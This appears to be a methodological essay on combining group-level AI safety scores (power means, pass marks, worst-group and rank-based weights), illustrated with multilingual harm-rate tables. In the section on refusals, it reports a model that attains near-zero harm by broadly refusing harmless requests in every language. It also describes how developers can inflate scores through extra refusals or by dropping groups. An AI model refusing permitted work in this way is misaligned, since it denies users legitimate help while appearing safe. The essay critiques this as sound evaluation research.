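Monnier and colleagues tested this for rules that measure gaps between groups, not for power means. They began with five invented sets of scores for four groups. In one set, every group had the same score. The other four sets ran from 0.1 to 0.9 but differed in between, so the rule that measures the largest gap rated them the same. Four other gap rules produced four different rankings.

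They then trained seven classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, on the census data that Cousins also used. They divided people into ten groups by sex and race and measured how many of each group's high earners a classifier recognized. Each classifier came out fairest under at least one rule, so a tester who wanted a particular winner could have found a rule to justify it. One classifier ranked first when judged by the largest gap and last under every rule that counts how many gaps exceed a threshold.

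They compared the rules on 1,000 random sets of scores for each number of groups. Based on the rank correlations given earlier, two rules ordered roughly 7% to 14% of pairs of sets differently with four groups, and roughly 11% to 26% with eight. Random scores probably exaggerate the disagreement, because real models that do well for one group tend to do well for others.

Power means should disagree with each other less than gap rules do, because they all depend on how high the scores are. Three groups at 0.9 and one at 0.1 have the same gaps as three at 0.1 and one at 0.9, but any power mean is higher for the first set.

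Park and Kim (2026) compared power means in *PRISM-VLM*, though for skills instead of user groups. They scored 42 small models that handle images and text on seven abilities, such as counting objects and sticking to a correct answer under pressure, and combined the scores with a harmonic mean. Switching to the ordinary average moved some models by up to ten places, but the overall order hardly changed. Rankings by the average, the geometric mean and the minimum each had a rank correlation of at least 0.94 with the harmonic ranking.

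The models that moved most had one very low score. Claude Haiku 4.5 averages 0.55 over the seven abilities, slightly more than InternVL3.5-2B's 0.53. But Haiku's harmonic mean is 0.31, compared with 0.47 for InternVL3.5-2B, because Haiku scored 0.08 for sticking to correct answers.

That score depends on how the test defines failure. The testers challenged each correct answer up to three times and suggested a specific wrong answer only on the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually abandoned its correct answer before then. When Park and Kim counted only cases where a model adopted the suggested wrong answer, Haiku's score rose from 0.08 to 0.78. That change would double its harmonic mean to 0.61 but raise its average only from 0.55 to 0.65. A low exponent therefore makes the total depend heavily on whether the lowest score measures the right thing.

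### Eight models in eleven languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, gives eight models' harm rates by language, meaning the share of harmful requests each model complied with. The table shows the results of five rules for combining scores across 11 of the languages, from Albanian to Chinese, weighted equally. All figures are percentages. The last column combines harm rates, so lower is better.

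| Model | Average | Cobb-Douglas | p = −1 | Minimum | p = 2 on harm rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-27B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| gpt-oss | 99.65 | 99.65 | 99.65 | 98.1 | 0.7 |
| gemma-31B | 97.80 | 97.79 | 97.78 | 94.7 | 2.7 |
| Ap1.5-8B | 97.31 | 97.16 | 97.01 | 82.8 | 5.8 |
| Llama-70B | 97.20 | 97.13 | 97.06 | 90.2 | 4.5 |
| Ap-70B | 93.15 | 93.10 | 93.06 | 88.3 | 7.4 |
| Olmo-32B | 87.95 | 87.59 | 87.21 | 73.2 | 14.4 |
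| Ap-8B | 86.52 | 86.35 | 86.19 | 78.6 | 14.5 |

Cobb-Douglas ranks the models in the same order as the average. The harmonic mean and p = 2 on harm rates each reverse one of the 28 pairs of models, putting Llama-70B ahead of Ap1.5-8B. The minimum reverses three pairs, and Ap1.5-8B falls from fourth place to sixth.

Ap1.5-8B complied with no harmful requests in four of the languages, but with 17.2% of them in Amharic and 8.1% in Basque. Llama-70B's highest rates were 9.8% in Bengali and 9.4% in Amharic. When harm rates are combined, an exponent of 1.1 is already enough to put Llama-70B ahead.

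The two models' averages are so close that their order means little. The figures for Basque are nearly all multiples of 1/75, so the test probably had about 75 requests in that language. One more unsafe answer in Basque would then lower Ap1.5-8B's average by 0.12 points, more than its lead of 0.11. The two models' minimums differ by more than seven points, which is more than one or two answers could produce.

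For most pairs of models in this table, the choice of function doesn't matter. It matters when two models have similar averages but one has a bad failure. A developer choosing between two versions of a model most needs help in this case, because she has almost no reason to prefer either based on the average.

### Training on the combined score

A developer can also train a model to raise the combined score. The function then determines which groups' errors get the most weight in training.

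The clearest test is Cousins's income classifier, which improved for small groups as the exponent rose from 1 to 32. But raising the exponent also made the classifier fit chance patterns in those groups' data more closely. Native Americans, one of the smallest groups, made up about 470 of the 48,842 people. With a tenth of the data held back for testing, only about 47 of them were available to check whether the improvement was real.

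In the first version of the experiment, Cousins divided each group's error by its share of high earners, which made errors count for more in poorer groups. A second version left out this step, and the groups with the highest error rates were men, white people and Asian people. Raising the exponent then improved the training results for those groups and worsened them for the others. A high exponent helps whichever group has the highest measured harm, so a developer has to get the measure of harm right before raising the exponent.

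Developers often train language models by asking people to compare pairs of responses, then adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer. Pooling comparisons from different groups creates a further problem, as Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) show in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. Suppose half the people value three options at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The options tie in the pooled comparisons, so the developer could choose one that is worthless to half the people. If the developer instead estimates each group's values separately and maximizes the product or the minimum of the groups' values, the middle option wins.

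The theory covers three targets: the average, the Cobb-Douglas product and the minimum. The main simulation had 24 groups with three kinds of preferences. Training for the product alone scored higher than pooled training by all three measures. Pooled training still fell well short with more data, because one set of values can't describe three kinds of preferences.

Zhong and colleagues didn't train a model on the average of separately estimated values, so their simulation doesn't show that the product is a better target than the average. Most of the gain may come from keeping the groups separate. They also assume that people report their preferences honestly, and note later work showing that this kind of training can reward misreporting.

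A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by using the function only to choose among finished candidates. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) does this for programs that allocate scarce help, such as support from a health worker. A language model writes many candidate rules for setting priorities, a simulation scores each rule for each group the user wants to prioritize, and the user chooses whether to pick the winner by the average, product or minimum of those scores. An earlier system let the language model pick the winner, and it sometimes picked a rule that harmed one of the two groups it was supposed to help, even when another candidate was better for both.

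### A pass mark for every group

The simplest alternative to a combined score is a pass mark, a safety rate that the model must reach for every group. Four of the eight models in the table pass at 90% (Qwen-27B, gpt-oss, gemma-31B and Llama-70B), but only Qwen-27B and gpt-oss pass at 95%.

A power mean lets good results for other groups make up for a failure in one group, but a pass mark for each group doesn't. This difference grows with the number of groups. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 30% for one group and 1% for 99 others, with all groups weighted equally. The power mean of its harm rates at p = 2 is 3.2%, so it beats a model with a harm rate of 4% for every group. With only four groups, the same failure gives a power mean of 15%. A tester could raise the exponent to correct for this, but a pass mark of 90%, which allows a harm rate of at most 10%, rejects the model however many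 groups there are.

A pass mark is also easier to explain, because a user can check whether her group reached 90% without knowing about exponents, weights or the other groups' scores.

A pass mark mainly hides how far each group's score is from the mark. A model with 0.90 for every group and one with 0.99 for every group both pass, and a group that misses by a fraction of a point counts the same as one that misses by 40 points. This also affects what developers work on. Ap-70B misses a 90% mark only in Bosnian and Bulgarian, by less than two points each, so its developer could pass with a small improvement, raising the average by 0.3 points. Ap1.5-8B would need to gain more than seven points in Amharic and would get no credit for the first six. Once a group has passed, the pass mark gives the developer no further reason to improve that group's score.

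When a group's score is close to the minimum, chance strongly affects whether a model passes. The Bengali figures are consistent with a test of 193 requests. If that is right, Llama-70B would have failed with one more unsafe answer. With many groups, even a good model can fail by chance. If a model's true safety rate is 95% for each of 11 groups and each group has 100 cases, it has about a 12% chance of scoring below 90% for at least one group. A model with a true rate of exactly 90% for each of four groups would fail more than nine times in ten, even with 1,000 cases per group.

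The tester therefore has to choose between the pessimist's measure, which requires the lower end of each group's confidence interval to reach the mark, and the optimist's, which requires only the upper end to reach it. Under the pessimist's measure, a group needs at least 29 test cases to pass a 90% mark at 95% confidence, and with only 29, all of them must be safe. This measure is still better for severe harms, because users can't undo the harm, while the developer can usually pay for more test cases.

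A pass mark for safety should be a fixed level, because a model can meet a relative one by scoring worse for some groups. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) lists rules from fairness research, including the "80% rule", which requires every group's score to be at least 80% of the average. Model A fails this rule because its lowest score, 0.70, is only 76% of its average, 0.9175. It would pass if its scores for the other three groups fell from 0.99 to 0.93.

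Choosing the minimum is as much a judgement as choosing an exponent, but testers often have more evidence to base it on. They can check how safe the alternatives are, such as a search engine or an earlier model that people already use. If no model meets the minimum for some group, testers also have to decide whether that group is better off with an unsafe model or with none.

A pass mark can't rank the models that pass, so it works best with a second rule. For example, *BabelSafe* (2026), a test of programs that detect unsafe text in many languages, highlights the lowest false-alarm rates only among programs that catch at least half of the unsafe text. Without that condition, a program that never raised an alarm would look best.

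### The worst group and rank-based weights

The worst-group score can rank models without a pass mark. But it rewards improvement in only one group at a time. The developer of Ap1.5-8B would gain nothing by improving any language except Amharic until Amharic caught up with Basque, even if an easy fix were available for all the others.

Averaging the worst few groups is less extreme than taking the minimum. Llama-70B averages 91.5% over its three worst languages, and Ap1.5-8B averages 91.0% over its three worst. Llama-70B still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from more than seven points under the minimum to half a point, because Llama-70B is weak in three languages and Ap1.5-8B mainly in two.

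This is a special case of the rank-based weighting behind the Gini coefficient. Monnier and colleagues describe that weighting for gaps, but it also works for scores. With weights of 0.4 for the worst group and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the others, Model A scores 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.874, below Model B's 0.90. Model A would tie if its fourth group had a rate of 0.765.

Rank-based weights avoid several problems of power means. With the same weights, model A's total harm is 0.126, which is 1 − 0.874, so the ranking is the same whether the tester uses safety rates or harm rates. If both models become ten times safer, B still ranks higher, with total harm of 1% compared with 1.26% for A. A safety score of zero for one group lowers the total by a limited amount, so no floor is needed.

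However, rank-based weights ignore how far behind a group is, so a one-point gain for the worst group counts the same whether its rate is 0.70 or 0.10. Groups with nearly equal scores can also swap ranks by chance, which changes how much a later improvement to each of them counts. And a group's score can affect which of two models ranks higher even if that score is the same under both. For a tester who accepts these drawbacks, rank-based weights are a serious alternative to CES, and they are easier to explain than an exponent.

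Han and colleagues note that a public competition to detect toxic comments combined group scores using a power mean with p = −5. With that exponent, Model A would score 0.848, well below Model B. Han and colleagues also recommend that researchers report the size of each group, the score within groups, the combining function and the reason for choosing it.

### Refusing more and understanding less

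A model that refuses every request has a perfect safety score for every group, so it gets a perfect combined score under all of these rules, even though it is useless.

A developer can also raise a group's safety rate by making the model refuse more of that group's requests. Suppose the developer of Model A makes it refuse a random half of the fourth group's requests, harmful or not. The group's harm rate falls from 30% to 15%, and its safety rate rises to 0.85.

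| Rule | Model A | Model A with extra refusals | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.918 | 0.955 | 0.90 |
| Rank-based weights | 0.874 | 0.934 | 0.90 |
| Worst-group score | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| p = 2 on harm rates | 15.0% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Pass mark of 0.80 | fails | passes | passes |

Model A now beats B under p = 2 and under rank-based weights, although the only change is that its worst-served users, the fourth group, get half as many answers. The rules that protect this group most also give the developer the strongest reason to give it fewer answers.

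Safety rates don't count refusals of harmless requests, and this already affects real scores. The model gpt-oss is second in the table of eight models under every rule, but *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that it refuses many harmless requests in every language and attributes its near-zero harm rate to broad refusal. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models that handle images and text, finds both slightly more harmful answers and more refusals of harmless requests in languages with less training data, so a safety rate understates how much worse the models serve speakers of those languages.

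A model can also seem safe because it doesn't understand the request. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), six models complied with fewer harmful instructions in Yoruba than in English (12% against 27%) but also refused fewer (12% against 52%). *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) counts such cases separately in a test of eight speech models. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of unsafe responses, 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its responses were harmless only because it misunderstood the request. It understood and rejected the request in 85.8% of its responses, and on that measure it drops to third, behind Qwen3-Omni (87.8%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (86.3%).

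Misunderstood requests may also distort the Amharic results. Ap-8B complied with 13.5% of harmful requests on average but only 3.8% in Amharic, its lowest rate in any of the 11 languages. If the rate is low because the model's Amharic is poor, a later model with better Amharic could look less safe in that language, and a rule that gives most weight to the worst group would penalize the improvement.

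The remedy is to test each group with harmless requests as well. Each group's score could then be the average of its safety rate and the share of its harmless requests that the model answers. If Model A originally answered all of them, the extra refusals lower the fourth group's score from 0.85 to 0.675. Under every rule in the table, the change would then lower the developer's overall score or leave it the same. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recommends measuring both kinds of error for each language and dialect, and says a fix for one kind is unfinished until its effect on the other has been measured. Equal weights for the two are only a starting point, since wrongly refusing a recipe matters much less than wrongly giving instructions for a weapon.

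Developers can also leave a group out. Without Amharic, Ap1.5-8B would average 98.8%, rise from fourth place to third and pass a 90% mark in every remaining language. A pass mark strengthens the incentive to do this, because a model can fail on a single group. The tester should keep the list of groups fixed and mark an unsupported language as unsupported in the results instead of dropping it.

### Publishing every score, and when one number is needed

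Publishing every group's score hides the least information and is also the most useful option for many readers. A clinic with Amharic-speaking patients needs to know how a model does in Amharic, not its average over 11 languages. Olmo-32B is seventh of the eight models on average but fourth in Amharic, with a harm rate of 2.8%, while Ap1.5-8B is last in Amharic. The clinic couldn't learn this from any of the five combined scores. It should also check that Olmo-32B understands Amharic.

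Separate scores can also show differences between models with nearly the same combined score. Park and Kim found three models whose harmonic means were within 0.007 of each other but whose scores for sticking to correct answers were 0.89, 0.31 and 0.36. They treat the seven separate scores as the main result and plan to release the data so users can apply their own weights. In their study of requests for illegal help, Wang and colleagues plot the safety rate for every ethnic and religious group with its 95% confidence interval, so readers can see which differences could be due to chance.

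Such reporting is still rare in some fields. Savoldi and colleagues found that only 11 of 38 speech models had a safety evaluation that named the languages tested, and only three of those covered any language besides English. The rest have no scores from different languages to combine.

Full reporting also has drawbacks. People who want help with a crime can see which language to use, though they could find this out by trying a few. Readers have to weigh the groups themselves, and may just average the column or look at the groups they already care about. The results also become unreadable when there are many groups. Eight models in 11 languages give 88 scores, which fit on a page, but eight models and 2,592 groups would give more than 20,000.

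One number is necessary when a decision must be automatic or follow a rule set in advance. Training needs a single target, and a developer who saves hundreds of versions of a model during training can't study a table of group scores for each. Monnier and colleagues give model selection, audits and compliance with policy as examples, and note that many of these happen in automated systems where nobody looks closely at the context. But an audit that ends in a yes or no needs only a pass mark for each group.

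A minimum for each group is therefore better when someone has to decide whether to release or approve a model, the possible harm is severe, and each group has enough test cases to show whether the model meets the minimum. It works poorly for training, because progress on a group far below the minimum would not count, and for comparing models that all pass or all fail. A combined score is better for those tasks, as long as it also counts refusals of harmless requests.
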